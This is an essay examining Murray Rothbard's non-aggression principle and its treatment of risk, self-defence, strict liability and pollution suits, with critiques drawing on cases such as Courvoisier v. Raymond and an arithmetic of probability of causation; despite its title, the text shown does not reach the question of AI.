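# Rothbard on pollution, risk and aggression, and what his view implies for dangerous AI

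## What did Rothbard count as aggression?

Murray Rothbard (1926–1995) was an American economist and political philosopher, and one of the main thinkers behind modern libertarianism. He held that the law should forbid aggression and nothing else, and he defined aggression as the physical invasion of another person's body or property. In his view, force is permissible only against aggression, and not against anything else people do to one another, however cruel or harmful. Libertarians call this rule the non-aggression principle. Many people who are not libertarians would accept some version of it, but Rothbard took the word "physical" unusually literally.

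Rothbard took his method in economics from his teacher Ludwig von Mises, the leading Austrian economist of the time, and modelled his treatise *Man, Economy, and State* (1962) on Mises's *Human Action*. His main work of political philosophy was *The Ethics of Liberty* (1982). His long Cato Journal article *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* (1982) applies the theory to smoke, noise and radiation, and contains most of what he wrote on risk. Rothbard was also an anarchist. A state taxes people and forbids anyone else to sell protection and justice on its territory, and he counted both as aggression. His follower Hoppe (1998) stresses in his *Introduction to The Ethics of Liberty* that Rothbard assumed there would always be thieves and murderers, even without a state, and that someone would have to restrain them by force.

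### Self-ownership and first use

Rothbard borrowed his definition of a right from the philosopher James Sadowsky. On this definition, you have a right to do something if it would be immoral for others to stop you by physical force or the threat of it, even if the act itself is wrong. For example, a man may be wrong to drink himself to death but still have a right to do it, so his friends may plead with him or shun him, but they may not lock him up. Rothbard's political philosophy therefore covers only the part of ethics that concerns when people may use violence.

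The first of Rothbard's rights is self-ownership, each person's full control over his or her own body. In *The Ethics of Liberty* he argues for it by ruling out the two alternatives, that one group owns everyone else or that everyone owns an equal share of everyone else. He rejects the first because an ethic for human beings must apply to all of them alike, and a doctrine that gives the Hohenzollerns a natural right to command everyone else does not. Equal shares would pass that test, but nobody could act without the consent of all the other part-owners, and the human race would soon die out. In practice, he adds, a ruling class would take over the supervision, so one group would again own the rest.

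This kind of argument depends on a complete list of alternatives, and a commentary on the book at Econlib objects that Rothbard's leaves out "an infinity of hybrid scenarios". For example, people might own themselves in nearly every respect but owe a small tax or be banned from driving recklessly. Rothbard answers that if a world without self-ownership would be fatal, any step towards it also goes against what is good for human life, and that partly owning other people is no better in principle than owning them completely. This seems too quick, because a ban on reckless driving binds everyone equally and isn't fatal, so neither of his objections to the two extremes applies to it. The omission matters here because any general rule against endangering other people would be a hybrid of this sort.

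The philosopher Matt Zwolinski objects instead that Rothbard slides from a description to a norm. Rothbard begins with Robinson Crusoe alone on his island, who discovers that his mind commands his body, and calls this command natural ownership. But ownership is a claim that other people should leave Crusoe's arm alone, which doesn't follow from the fact that he controls it. Block, who takes Rothbard's side in the dispute, agrees that ownership is a claim on other people and that the matter is moot for a man with no neighbours. The justification for the right of self-ownership therefore depends on the argument by elimination, which has the weakness just described.

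Rothbard's second principle concerns things outside the body. Whoever first uses an unowned resource, in John Locke's phrase "mixing his labour" with it, becomes its owner and can sell it, give it away or leave it to an heir. Rothbard calls this homesteading, after the settlers who gained title to land by farming it. Ownership requires use, so Crusoe cannot claim the whole island merely by landing on it first, any more than Columbus could have claimed an empty America by sighting it. If Friday clears a plot on the far shore, he owns it, and Crusoe commits aggression if he drives him off.

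That last case shows how much of the theory depends on title. An onlooker cannot always tell from a scuffle who the aggressor is. Suppose A steals B's watch, and months later B finds him and snatches it back. B has used force, and A was wearing the watch, but B has not invaded anything that was justly A's. Rothbard's principle protects each individual's person and *just* property, so it presupposes his account of ownership.

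### Invasion instead of harm

In *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution*, Rothbard argues that no action should be illegal unless it invades another's person or just property, and that the invasion "must be concrete and physical". He rejected John Stuart Mill's more familiar standard, that people should be free so long as they do not harm others, because he thought "harm" far too vague a word to justify violence. In one of his examples, Jim is about to win Susan's hand when Bob wins her instead. Bob has harmed Jim, perhaps more deeply than a burglar could have, yet no one thinks Jim may ask a court to keep Bob away. In another, a man's razor blade business may lose much of its value when a competitor brings out a better blade, coated with Teflon to prevent cuts. The man has no claim against the competitor, and Rothbard says this is not because shavers benefit from the better blade, though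 they do.

Rothbard's reason is that owners have a right to the physical integrity of their property but not to its value. A thing's value is what other people will pay for it, so a right to a certain value would be a right to other people's money. He applies the same reasoning to reputation, which consists of other people's opinions, and concludes that libel and slander should be legal.

Rothbard did not think aggression required harm either. Spitting in a man's face or pulling off his hat does negligible damage, but he agreed with the courts that both are batteries, the legal term for actual invasions of someone's body. Less clear cases required him to explain what counts as a physical invasion. A man who points a gun at someone has touched nobody, but he has begun an invasion by an overt act, and his target may shoot first. Rothbard considered visible smoke an invasion in itself, but counted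 radio waves only if they were proven to harm someone.

The two examples are persuasive, but in both the loss results from the free choice of a third person who owed the loser nothing. Jim loses Susan because she chooses Bob, and the razor-maker loses his customers because they choose another blade. Forbidding such losses would override those choices. But when someone exposes his neighbour to a danger, his conduct creates the risk directly, without anyone else's choice. One can therefore accept everything Rothbard says about suitors and razors and still doubt that physical invasion is the only thing the law may forbid.

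### The shopkeeper and the policeman

Claims for invasion belong mostly to tort law. A tort is a wrong for which the victim can sue. If the suit succeeds, the court orders the wrongdoer to pay damages or to stop, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Tort Law*. In a criminal case, the state brings the charge and punishes the offender. Tort law has two ways of deciding who pays for accidental damage. Under negligence, defendants are liable only if they failed to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. Under strict liability, they must pay for the injury they caused, however careful or well-meaning they were.

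Rothbard illustrates the difference with a case from Colorado. One night in June 1892, Auguste Courvoisier, a jeweller who lived above his shop in South Denver, woke to find men trying the door. They got in through another entrance and began knocking at his sister's room. He drove them out with a revolver and fired into the air, and they threw stones and pieces of brick. Edwin Raymond, a special policeman who had heard the shot from across the street, walked towards Courvoisier, calling out that he was an officer. Courvoisier shaded his eyes, took aim and shot him. He testified that he was without his glasses, had heard nothing to suggest that Raymond was a policeman, and had seen him reach for his hip pocket. Raymond sued for $30,150, and the jury awarded him $3,143, according to the case report.

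The trial judge had told the jurors to find for Raymond if they believed that he was not in fact assaulting Courvoisier. That instruction amounts to strict liability, under which an honest mistake is no defence. The Supreme Court of Colorado reversed the judgment in *Courvoisier v. Raymond* (1896). Chief Justice Hayt wrote that self-defence could also cover a man who wrongly believed himself in danger, provided that his fears were reasonable in the circumstances, and that the jury should have had the chance to consider whether Courvoisier's were. Rothbard reports the appeal judges as holding that Courvoisier *had* acted reasonably, but they did not go that far. Hayt allowed that a properly instructed jury might well have reached the same verdict.

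The slip does not affect Rothbard's argument, which is that the trial judge was right. "Reasonable", he says, is a vague and subjective standard, and it leaves victims like Raymond with a bullet wound and no compensation. His main argument turns the case around. Suppose that Raymond had seen what was coming and had been quick enough to fire first. Surely he would have been entitled to. But one may use force only against an aggressor, so Courvoisier must have been the aggressor, and his sincerity cannot change that. Rothbard applies the same test to a bystander, Brown, whom Smith hits by accident while shooting at an attacker. Smith owes Brown damages, and has a separate claim of his own against the attacker. (The Colorado court had relied on an earlier decision that went the other way on just such facts.)

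The strength of this argument depends on the step from "Raymond could have defended himself" to "Courvoisier was an aggressor". Anyone who believes that we may fend off an innocent threat, such as a sleepwalker with a knife, will want to separate the question of whether force is permitted from the question of whether its target is an aggressor. Rothbard cannot separate them, because his principle allows force only against aggressors.

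Rothbard took much of his legal theory from Richard Epstein, an American law professor whose 1973 article *A Theory of Strict Liability* based liability on plain causal statements such as "A hit B". Epstein argued partly from the practice of the older common law, and *Richard Epstein, strict liability, and the history of torts* concludes that later research has not overturned his reading of it. The theory itself is more contested. *Richard Epstein and the Cold War in Torts* singles out a well-known critique by Stephen Perry, *The Impossibility of General Strict Liability*. For Rothbard, history could not settle whether the theory was right, because he insisted that custom has no authority of its own and that judges should throw out any part of it that conflicts with just principles.

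Epstein wanted to keep a separate criminal law, but Rothbard would have abolished it. Prosecutors act in the name of society or the state, and Rothbard denied that anyone can wrong either one. He held that only individuals suffer invasions, so only the victim, or the victim's heirs and assigns, may bring a case. If the victim of an assault is a pacifist who prefers to let the matter go, a district attorney may not overrule him, just as no one may collect a debt that the creditor has forgiven. Tort courts could still punish wrongdoers, including with prison or forced labour to repay the victim. Since every judgment against a defendant is an act of force, Rothbard wanted the plaintiff in every case to provide proof beyond a reasonable doubt, as criminal courts now require.

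### Efficiency as a rival standard

Rothbard developed these views in opposition to economists, most famously Ronald Coase, who also put property at the centre of the law but thought its allocation a matter of efficiency. Suppose that smoke from a railway does $100,000 of damage to a farmer's orchard. If the farmer has the right to clean air, the railway will fit a smoke-control device that costs $80,000, but if the device costs $120,000, it will pay damages instead. If the railway has the right to smoke, the farmer will buy the device at $80,000 but not at $120,000. The right therefore affects who bears the cost but not whether the device is fitted. This assumes that bargaining is free. Where it is not, Coase and Harold Demsetz would, on Rothbard's account, assign the right to minimise total transaction costs. Rothbard replied that the farmer might love his orchard and want $1 million to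 give it up. If he held the right, he would get an injunction and the smoke would stop, but without it he could never raise the money and the smoke would continue. Rothbard argued that such costs are subjective, so no judge can add them up, and that a judge who could would still have to explain why efficiency should outrank justice. He would instead decide the case by asking whose property the smoke had invaded and who had been there first.

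Rothbard also refuses to add up costs when he judges risk. His rule is strict with anyone proven to have invaded another, however careful that person was, and lenient with everyone else. Courvoisier must pay because his bullet struck a man who was not attacking him. But much dangerous conduct has not struck anyone yet and may never do so, which leaves open how Rothbard would treat a person who only endangers others.

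## Why did Rothbard hold that a risk alone is not aggression?

Rothbard held that nobody may use force against a person who merely endangers others. Force becomes permissible only when the danger turns into an imminent threat in the form of an overt act, meaning an action that directly begins an invasion. Until then, everyone has to live with the danger, which Rothbard called each person's "proper burden of risk".

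### The overt act

The rule comes from the old tort of assault, an act that makes someone expect a battery at any moment. *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* lists insults, vague threats about the future and the mere possession of a weapon among the things that fall short of assault. Suppose Smith has an abnormal fear of frowns, and Jones frowns at him from across the street. Even if Smith is sure that Jones is about to kill him, he may not shoot until Jones points a gun at him.

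Rothbard took the exact wording of the test from Randy Barnett, a libertarian legal scholar. Barnett wrote in 1977 that the act must be "more than 'risky'" and must go beyond mere preparation that is remote in time and place from the crime. The act also had to tend directly, "in some substantial degree", to accomplish the crime, and the person had to have a specific intent to commit it. Rothbard reports in a footnote that Barnett had since withdrawn the intent requirement because the action is what matters.

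This correction matters because, under a test that required intent, no one could forcibly stop a man who was about to hurt somebody by accident, such as a driver reversing towards a child he has not seen. Without the intent requirement, the test is how far the act has gone and how directly it leads to the injury. This also fits Rothbard's view that Courvoisier's good faith was no defence. But "substantial degree" is vague, and it is hard to say how strongly an act tends towards an injury without saying how likely the injury is.

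Epstein thought that failed attempts were a reason to keep a separate criminal law, since they may injure nobody. Barnett replied that most failed attempts are still lesser invasions. An attempted murder is usually an assault and battery, and an attempted burglary is usually a trespass. Even when an attempt invades nothing, the fear it causes is an assault if the victim finds out about it. That leaves only attempts that nobody knows about, which no legal system can prosecute. Rothbard called this rebuttal conclusive, but it doesn't quite cover a sniper who misses so widely that his target learns of the shot a year later. The bullet touched neither the target nor his property, and by the time he learns of it, no attack is imminent.

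Rothbard gives the same rule in the self-defence chapter of *The Ethics of Liberty*, which Mises Daily reprinted as *The Right to Self-Defense*. A threat must be "palpable, immediate, and direct", and he regards any looser standard as an excuse for attacking people. Whoever uses defensive force must prove that the aggression had begun, and in unclear cases people should leave one another alone. A footnote to the 1982 article is a little more permissive. In it, Rothbard quotes the nineteenth-century anarchist Benjamin Tucker, who also ruled out force in doubtful cases, except where the need is "so imperative that we must use it to save ourselves". Rothbard does not comment on the exception.

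Rothbard did accept risk as a reason for using force once an overt act had begun. He wanted the victim of any personal attack to be free to use deadly force, because any attack might turn out to be murderous and the victim cannot know whether the attacker will stop short of killing. Rothbard therefore needs a good reason why the chance of a death should justify force just after the overt act begins but not just before.

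### Can the law reduce risk?

Rothbard argued that the law cannot reduce risk overall, because life is always risky and relieving one person of a risk places it on someone else. He acknowledged that making people wait for an overt act before they defend themselves seems to expose them to undue danger. They are in more danger from attackers under such a rule, but in less danger from excited neighbours who might shoot them in supposed self-defence. He concluded that the law can only decide who bears a risk, and that it needs a principle other than reducing risk to do so, which the ban on aggression provides.

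The idea of a burden of risk came from another libertarian, Williamson Evers, who had called it the "proper assumption of risk". Rothbard renamed it because lawyers already used "assumption of risk" to mean that a plaintiff who agreed to a danger cannot sue over it, whereas Rothbard's burden applies whether or not anyone agrees to it. In his view, all people bear the risks to their own bodies and property. They may reduce this burden by voluntary means, such as buying insurance or paying someone to post a bond, but they may not force other people to bear it for them.

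Rothbard is right that self-defence involves a trade-off, but the rule a town chooses can change the total number of deaths. Suppose a town's law lets people shoot anyone who frowns at them, and that each year this kills fifty harmless men and stops one murderer. If the town starts to require a drawn gun, nervous neighbours kill fifty fewer people a year and murderers kill one more. This reduction in deaths seems to be a large part of the overt-act test's appeal.

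The claim does worse when the danger comes from someone's explosives. Suppose that a warehouse full of them stands near 1,000 people, each of whom has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in an explosion in any given year. The expected number of deaths is 1,000 × 1/1,000, or one a year. A new rule makes the owner store the explosives in small lots behind thick walls, which cuts each neighbour's chance to 1 in 10,000 and the expected number of deaths to 0.1. Over ten years, ten expected deaths become one. (It makes no difference to the sum whether the neighbours would die separately or all together. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing all 1,000 people at once also comes to one expected death a year.)

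The owner has to pay for the walls, but he does not take over his neighbours' risk of dying. Rothbard could answer that the owner now faces dangers of his own, such as fines or bankruptcy. Those dangers are real, but to show that the law had only shifted risk, Rothbard would have to show that they were exactly as large as the ones the neighbours had lost, and that the same was true of every other safety rule. There is no reason to expect that. The alternative is to deny that anyone can compare the two, so the claim that law only shifts risk depends on the claim that nobody can measure it.

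Rothbard did not always hold that law leaves total risk unchanged. In another chapter of *The Ethics of Liberty*, reprinted by Mises Daily as *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, he attacks the philosopher Robert Nozick's defense of a minimal state. He agrees there with Roy Childs, a fellow anarchist, that coercive interference with the market's provision for risk "increases risk to society". If a law can increase society's risk, repealing that law can reduce it.

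### Can anyone measure it?

Rothbard's deeper reason was that overall risk is a meaningless idea. He held that risk is subjective and unique to each individual, so no one can measure it, compare it between people or add it up. He had made the same objection to Coase's idea of social costs. If he is right, the figures of 1 and 0.1 are also meaningless, and the law cannot reduce overall risk because overall risk does not exist.

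Rothbard's own economics was less sweeping. In *Man, Economy, and State*, he adopts Frank Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. Risk concerns events that belong to a large class of similar events, where people know fairly well how often such events happen. A firm that makes bolts may know from long experience that 1 percent of them will be defective, without knowing which. Rothbard also imagines a thousand firms, none of which can tell whether it will have a fire next year, although "it is fairly well known that ten of them will". Uncertainty concerns single cases, such as the future demand for a product, where people know only some of the causes at work. Mises called these two situations class probability and case probability, and Rothbard agreed with him that only class probability can be expressed as a number. In the sequel, *Power and Market*, he again describes insurance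 as a way of handling dangers with "stable collective frequencies".

The example of the thousand firms is similar enough to that of the thousand neighbours to be a problem for Rothbard. If he can say that ten firms in a thousand will have a fire, someone else can say that a storage rule has cut the number from ten to one. In the chapter on Nozick, he restricts measurable risk to rare situations such as lotteries and roulette wheels, where the events are random, strictly homogeneous and repeated a very large number of times. Fires in a thousand firms are not like spins of a roulette wheel, yet his treatise treats them as insurable. His objection is much stronger for dangers with no track record, where a figure like 1 in 1,000 would be a guess, though a danger that nobody can measure isn't necessarily small.

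Part of the trouble is that "subjective" can mean two things. It may mean that people mind the same danger to different degrees. They do, but the walls around the explosives save the same number of lives however the neighbours feel about them. Or it may mean that the chance of dying is itself only an opinion, but Rothbard doesn't write about fires that way. Some risks can be compared without being measured. We can know that half a ton of explosives is less dangerous than a ton in the same shed without knowing how dangerous either is. Each neighbour can also see that the rule makes him safer without comparing his risk with anyone else's.

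Rothbard himself says that the overt-act rule makes life "less risky" for people who do not aggress, which he could not say if risks were beyond comparison. The remark is defensible if it covers only one person and one kind of danger, since a peaceful man has less to fear from nervous neighbours than he would under a looser rule. But the same man has more to fear from attackers, and if risk cannot be measured, it is hard to see how Rothbard could tell him whether he is safer on balance. Elsewhere Rothbard weighs different risks against each other without hesitation, telling Nozick that the risks of state tyranny are "far greater" than those of a few protection agencies with unreliable procedures.

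Rothbard's standard of proof for courts also depends on probability. He admitted that even proof beyond a reasonable doubt nearly always leaves some doubt, and that requiring proof "beyond a scintilla of doubt" would be unrealistic. He rejected the usual civil standard, the preponderance of the evidence, because a 51 percent case is barely better than chance. He never put a number on his own standard, but if it were, say, 95 percent, about five of every 100 defendants whose cases just met it would be innocent. So Rothbard's courts would expose innocent people to a risk of punishment, and he thought this acceptable because the risk is small. Whether a particular defendant committed a particular act is also a matter of what Mises called case probability, which can't be expressed in numbers. If judges can still tell a strong case from a weak one, they can presumably tell a grave danger from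 a slight one. Rothbard also says the doubt must be small enough to convince any "reasonable man", a standard he had dismissed in Courvoisier's case.

A good reply to part of this is that a court considers the probability that the defendant has committed aggression, while a storage rule concerns the probability that anyone will ever be hurt. The philosopher Warren (2026) defends Rothbard in this way in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*. A man who faces an armed intruder cannot be certain that the gun is real or loaded, but Warren denies that such doubt justifies coercing people who merely make an attack more likely. The intruder is beginning to cross a boundary, whereas a group of known robbers who meet for pizza only raise the probability that somebody will cross one. Warren therefore refuses to define aggression by a threshold of probability.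 His distinction explains how Rothbard can require a certain degree of proof in court without forbidding conduct because it reaches a certain degree of danger, though it doesn't support the claim that risks can't be compared. He also concedes in a footnote that the distinction would not obviously cover drunk driving or dangerous science experiments.

### Builders whose buildings stand

Rothbard applied his rule to all preventive legislation, using building codes as an example. Suppose A builds a house and sells it to B, and it promptly collapses. A should pay damages once B has proved his case in court. A building code, however, also coerces builders whose buildings are still standing. They must follow costly rules that often have little to do with safety, and the government never has to prove that they did any damage. In the 1982 article, Rothbard concludes that every statute and administrative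 regulation, including the Clean Air Act of 1970, is illegitimate because it forbids actions that are not overt acts of aggression, and that enforcing it is therefore itself an invasion. He adds that codes can make it harder for a buyer to recover damages after a collapse, since courts often let off a builder who passed all the inspections.

That last complaint is fair, but a legislature could meet it by keeping the code and no longer letting builders use compliance as a defence. Rothbard's main point depends on what he means by an innocent builder. Suppose two builders use the same bad cement and an earthquake brings down one of their houses. On his view, only the builder of that house has committed aggression, and nobody would have been entitled to stop either builder before the earthquake. He was at least consistent about judging people by results. In the self-defence chapter, he allows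 the police to beat a suspected murderer for information if the man turns out to be guilty, but considers the police criminals if he does not.

The example is also an easier case for Rothbard because B bought the house. B could have hired an inspector or asked for a guarantee, and the doctrine lets builders and buyers agree on a safety standard. A stranger walking past the wall has no such contract. If the wall falls on him, he or his heirs can sue, but he may not have anyone force the builder to strengthen it beforehand.

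### The argument from tyranny

Rothbard also tells Nozick that even if risk were measurable, and even if Nozick could name the point at which an activity becomes "too" risky, using force against it would still be aggression. Otherwise, he argues, there would be no limit to what the state could do in the name of safety.

Rothbard's favourite example was Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Its supporters argued that drinking makes crime more likely, and that the ban therefore defended people and their property. In the chapter on Nozick, Rothbard calls it an "undoubted fact" that people commit more crimes, and drive more carelessly, when they are drunk, but he denies that this entitled anyone to coerce people for drinking. He says one might as well argue that people who take no vitamins become irritable, that irritable people commit more crimes, and that the law should therefore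 make everyone take vitamins daily.

He then extended the argument to preventive detention. He claimed that black teenage boys were the group most likely to commit crimes in the United States, and asked why the state should not lock them all up until they were older, perhaps in comfortable camps with playgrounds. He expected his readers to be appalled, but thought they could not explain why if they accepted that a high enough risk justifies force. In his view, the only explanation is that no one may coerce a person who is not committing an overt act of aggression.

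A further argument is that nearly everything people do, including driving to work and keeping a dog, puts others in slightly more danger. A law against risk must set a threshold, and the officials who set it gain power by setting it low. They never have to show that any particular person would have done harm, whereas witnesses can see an overt act. Gordon (2014), in *Rothbard on Self-Defense and War*, applies the same reasoning to foreign policy. Epstein had warned that a country that waits for a direct threat may act too late. Gordon answers that the United States went to war in Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that did not exist. People who want to act early must rely on predictions, and their victims cannot prove that the predicted attack would never have come.

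This is Rothbard's most persuasive argument, and it shows that an increase in risk is not *sufficient* to justify force. But his examples differ from the warehouse in important ways. Prohibition restrained millions of drinkers to prevent crimes that some of them would later choose to commit, and the camps would hold boys for what other boys had done. The storage rule restrains a man whose own explosives could kill his neighbours without anyone else doing wrong. A legal system could require proof of this kind of direct danger, to a high standard, before allowing any force. It could then regulate the warehouse without restricting alcohol or vitamins.

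Rothbard would say that officials never keep to such limits. He saw "no stopping point" between Nozick's minimal state and a totalitarian one. This is a prediction about how governments behave, and the historical evidence for it is mixed. The internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War is the sort of thing he feared, but it did not develop from fire regulations.

### How immediate, how credible, how serious?

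The argument from tyranny also assumes that the overt-act test is clear enough to restrain the people who apply it. *The Limits of Armchair Theorizing* (Kinsella 2006) gives some reason to doubt this. A correspondent had asked Kinsella, a lawyer who largely shares Rothbard's outlook, how immediate, credible and serious a threat must be before the law may act on it. The correspondent gave several hard cases. One man threatens to kill you now, and another threatens to do it in ten years. Someone in a remote Montana town vows to strangle X if X ever shows up there, which X will almost certainly never do. An orchestra conductor wears a T-shirt that threatens death to players who are out of tune. Someone waves a water pistol at a stranger, who mistakes it for a real gun and shoots him.

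Kinsella departs from Rothbard on future threats. He tends to think that people may act against a distant threat if it is very credible, though this is easier to justify when the threat is more immediate. He is not certain that a threat has to meet all three conditions. He would punish a threat as a kind of attempted crime, and reduce the penalty according to how likely it was to succeed. A plot with one chance in four of succeeding might then get a quarter of the full sentence. But a plot is a single case, and Rothbard held that single cases do not have numerical probabilities.

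Kinsella calls these "continuum problems" and doubts that theorists can solve them by theory alone. He would leave them to judges and juries, who would consult general principles, local custom, precedent and their own sense of justice. Their answers might reasonably differ between societies. In the old West, for example, horse theft might carry the death penalty because a man without a horse could die, whereas today it is a fairly minor property crime. Kinsella also expects people to avoid the grey areas voluntarily, much as neighbours avoid building right up to an uncertain boundary.

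This is all sensible, but it weakens Rothbard's case. He wanted the criterion to be "clear and immediate and overt" because he feared how people would use a vague one. If judges have to consider how soon an attack might come and how likely it is, they exercise much the same judgment that he refused to allow legislators. Rothbard could still prefer judges, because a judge who misreads a threat wrongs one defendant, while a bad statute binds everyone. Kinsella also remarks in passing that he takes a similar view of negligence. If that includes carelessness that has not yet hurt anybody, his courts could penalise the owner of the warehouse before it exploded.

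## What must a victim of pollution prove?

A polluter has gone further than the owner of the warehouse, because his smoke has already entered other people's air and lungs. Rothbard therefore counted air pollution as invasion, and he wanted its victims to sue for damages and for an injunction, which is a court order to stop. But in *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* he attached six conditions to such a suit:

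1. The polluter must not have a homestead easement, a right to pollute that he earned by being there first.
2. If people cannot see, smell or feel the pollutant, the plaintiff must prove that it did actual harm.
3. The burden of proof falls on the plaintiff.
4. The plaintiff must prove strict causality, meaning that this defendant's act invaded this plaintiff.
5. The proof must leave no reasonable doubt.
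6. Only the person who did the polluting is liable, and not, for example, that person's employer.

Suppose Helen lives next to a smelter whose chimney gives off black smoke and an odourless gas, and she develops lung cancer. The owner runs the smelter himself, so she has no trouble meeting the sixth condition, but each of the others makes her case harder to prove.

### Who was there first?

Helen will probably lose if the smelter is older than her house. Rothbard's main example is an airport that opens among empty fields and sends X decibels of noise across them. If a developer later builds houses there, the residents cannot sue over that noise, because the airport has homesteaded the right to make it. They can sue only if the airport becomes louder, and only over the extra decibels. An airport that opens next to existing houses has no such right and is liable for all its noise. A factory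 can likewise homestead the right to emit a particular pollutant up to a certain amount.

Rothbard complained that courts rarely recognised such easements. In *Sturges v. Bridgman* (1879), an English physician had bought land next to a confectioner (Rothbard mistakenly calls him a pharmacist) whose mortar and pestle made the land vibrate. The vibrations caused no trouble until the physician built a consulting room there ten years later. He sued and won, but Rothbard thought he should have lost. Rothbard preferred *Bove v. Donner-Hanna Coke* (1932), in which a New York court refused to shut down a coke oven for a woman who had moved into an industrial district knowing its air was polluted.

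This seems fair for noise and smells, which buyers can notice before they buy, but much less fair for an odourless gas. Helen may not have known the gas was there, and a child born in her house never chose to move in. Rothbard also held that people own their bodies, so it is hard to see how the smelter's owner could have homesteaded a right to put poison into Helen's. He appears to accept this point for radio. A broadcaster homesteads a frequency even where the waves cross a neighbour's land, but a court should stop him if they prove harmful to the neighbour's person. Yet Rothbard makes no such exception for air pollution, and describes the right of the coke oven's owner as "absolute, overriding, and indefeasible".

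### Smoke and radio waves

Suppose instead that Helen's house came first. She can then stop the smoke without mentioning her cancer, because Rothbard held that smoke, bad smells and other pollution that the senses can detect are invasions in themselves. Any further damage only adds to what the polluter owes. But she must prove that the odourless gas harmed her.

He developed this rule from the old legal distinction between trespass and nuisance. A man who parks his car on someone else's lawn commits a trespass even if he does no damage, because the owner cannot use the space the car takes up. Fumes or vibrations from next door are usually nuisances, and the owner can sue over them only if they do some harm. Rothbard redrew the line so that smoke counts as a trespass, like the car, while radio waves count as a nuisance. Radio waves cross everyone's land all the time, but nobody notices them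 and they get in nobody's way. Some lawyers thought that modern instruments had made the distinction between visible and invisible obsolete, since they can detect invisible intrusions. Rothbard answered that a boundary crossing counts as an invasion only if it interferes with the owner's use or enjoyment of the property. If radio waves turned out to cause cancer, they would meet that test, and a court could stop a broadcaster once a victim had proved that the broadcaster's waves were responsible.

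He took the same view of low-level radiation. Virtually every person and object emits some, so he thought banning it would amount to an injunction against the human race.

Noise was a harder case, because people can hear it but everyone has to make some. Rothbard allowed suits only over "excessive" noise and admitted that the word was vague. In his view, people who move to a city must put up with a reasonable amount of noise, and anyone who wants a soundproof room must pay for it. He had rejected "reasonable" as a standard when Courvoisier relied on it, but he needed it for noise.

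The distinction between sensible and insensible pollution keeps radio legal, but it sometimes protects people better against the lesser harm. Someone who can smell a neighbour's pigs may get an injunction at once, whereas someone who breathes an odourless carcinogen must first prove that it has harmed him. This requirement matters little when a gas kills quickly, as carbon monoxide can in a closed room, because a doctor can identify the cause of death. But harm is hard to prove when a gas kills one person in a few thousand, twenty years later, through a disease that also has other causes.

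### "A hit B"

Rothbard says a plaintiff must prove a causal connection of the plain kind Epstein describes, "A hit B", and that hunches, plausibility and even "mere probability" are not enough. He quotes the legal scholar Milton Katz's example of a man with emphysema, who may prove that a factory polluted the air in his home but must separately prove that the pollution made him ill, since smoking might have caused the disease. Paul Downing observed that a victim must also show that emitter A did the damage and not emitter B, which is almost always impossible. Rothbard replied that if this is true, "we must assent uncomplainingly".

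He gave the same answer about radiation, where medical knowledge was often too limited for plaintiffs to prove their case. He thought this ignorance was a reason to protect defendants. He also pointed out that nature pollutes too, as Mount St. Helens had recently done when it erupted. He concluded that people have a right that no aggressor pollute their air, but no right to clean air as such.

Rothbard's best-known example concerns smoking. He writes that higher rates of lung cancer among smokers do not in themselves prove that smoking causes it, since many smokers never get the disease and many people who get it never smoked. The figures are "suggestive", but they fall short of scientific proof and even further short of legal proof. He imagines a woman with lung cancer who sues her husband for smoking at home, and he thinks she should lose. (A smoker who sued a cigarette company would have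 the further problem that he had chosen to take the risk.)

Rothbard's reason for doubting that smoking causes lung cancer is poor. His two facts show only that smoking does not always cause lung cancer and that other things can cause it too. Bullets cause deaths, even though many people survive being shot and many others die without being shot. A correlation alone does not prove causation, but by 1982 there had long been more evidence than that. The US Surgeon General had named smoking as a cause of lung cancer in 1964, partly because the risk rose with the number of cigarettes smoked and fell after people quit.

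The husband's case contains a better argument. Even if everyone knows that smoke causes lung cancer, a court cannot determine from this what caused one particular woman's cancer.

### The arithmetic of causation

Suppose the smelter's gas reaches a million people and raises the number who get lung cancer from 1,000 to 1,400, and careful research leaves no reasonable doubt that the gas is responsible for the increase. The gas therefore causes 400 of the 1,400 cases, but the tumours all look alike, so no doctor can tell which 400. For Helen and every other patient, the probability of causation, meaning the chance that the gas caused that patient's cancer, is 400/1,400, or about 29 percent.

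The general formula uses the relative risk, RR, which is the rate of disease among exposed people divided by the rate among similar people who were not exposed. Here it is 140/100, or 1.4. If the normal rate is 1, the exposed rate is RR and the excess is RR − 1. The share of cases due to the exposure is therefore:

probability of causation = (RR − 1)/RR

For the smelter this gives 0.4/1.4, or again 29 percent. The formula depends on three assumptions. First, the gas must cause the whole difference between the two groups. This would be false if, say, part of the difference arose because poorer people live near smelters and smoke more. Second, the patient must be typical of the exposed group. If Helen breathed far more of the gas than others did, her own probability is probably higher. Third, the gas must only add cases. If it also brings forward cancers that people would have got later anyway,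 it harms those people too, but the excess does not include them, so the formula gives too low a figure.

The following table applies the formula to a million exposed people, 1,000 of whom would have got the disease anyway.

| Relative risk | Cases | Cases due to the exposure | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1,400 | 400 | 29% |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 67% |
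| 15 | 15,000 | 14,000 | 93% |
| 20 | 20,000 | 19,000 | 95% |

A plaintiff who has only statistical evidence needs a relative risk above 2 to meet the ordinary civil standard, the preponderance of the evidence. If proof beyond a reasonable doubt means a 95 percent probability, she needs a relative risk above 20. Few pollutants come near that. Smoking might reach it, since common estimates put a smoker's risk of lung cancer at fifteen to thirty times a non-smoker's. Secondhand smoke raises the risk far less, so the wife in Rothbard's example would lose under either standard.

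Rothbard might not have accepted a statistical case even at 95 percent, because he wanted proof about the particular victim. Such proof sometimes exists. Mesothelioma, for instance, is a cancer so closely linked to asbestos that the diagnosis is strong evidence of the cause. But for most diseases, a plaintiff has only statistics.

Rothbard meant his standard to protect innocent defendants, and he thought it "far better to let an aggressive act slip through" than to coerce someone wrongly. But the defendant in Helen's case, the smelter's owner, is not innocent. No one seriously doubts that he has given about 400 people cancer, and the only doubt is which of the 1,400 patients they are. Yet if all 1,400 sue him, he wins every case. At a relative risk of 15, he could cause 14,000 cancers and still owe nothing, because each patient would have a 7 percent chance of having got the disease anyway.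 He could also keep releasing the gas, since nobody could prove the harm needed for an injunction.

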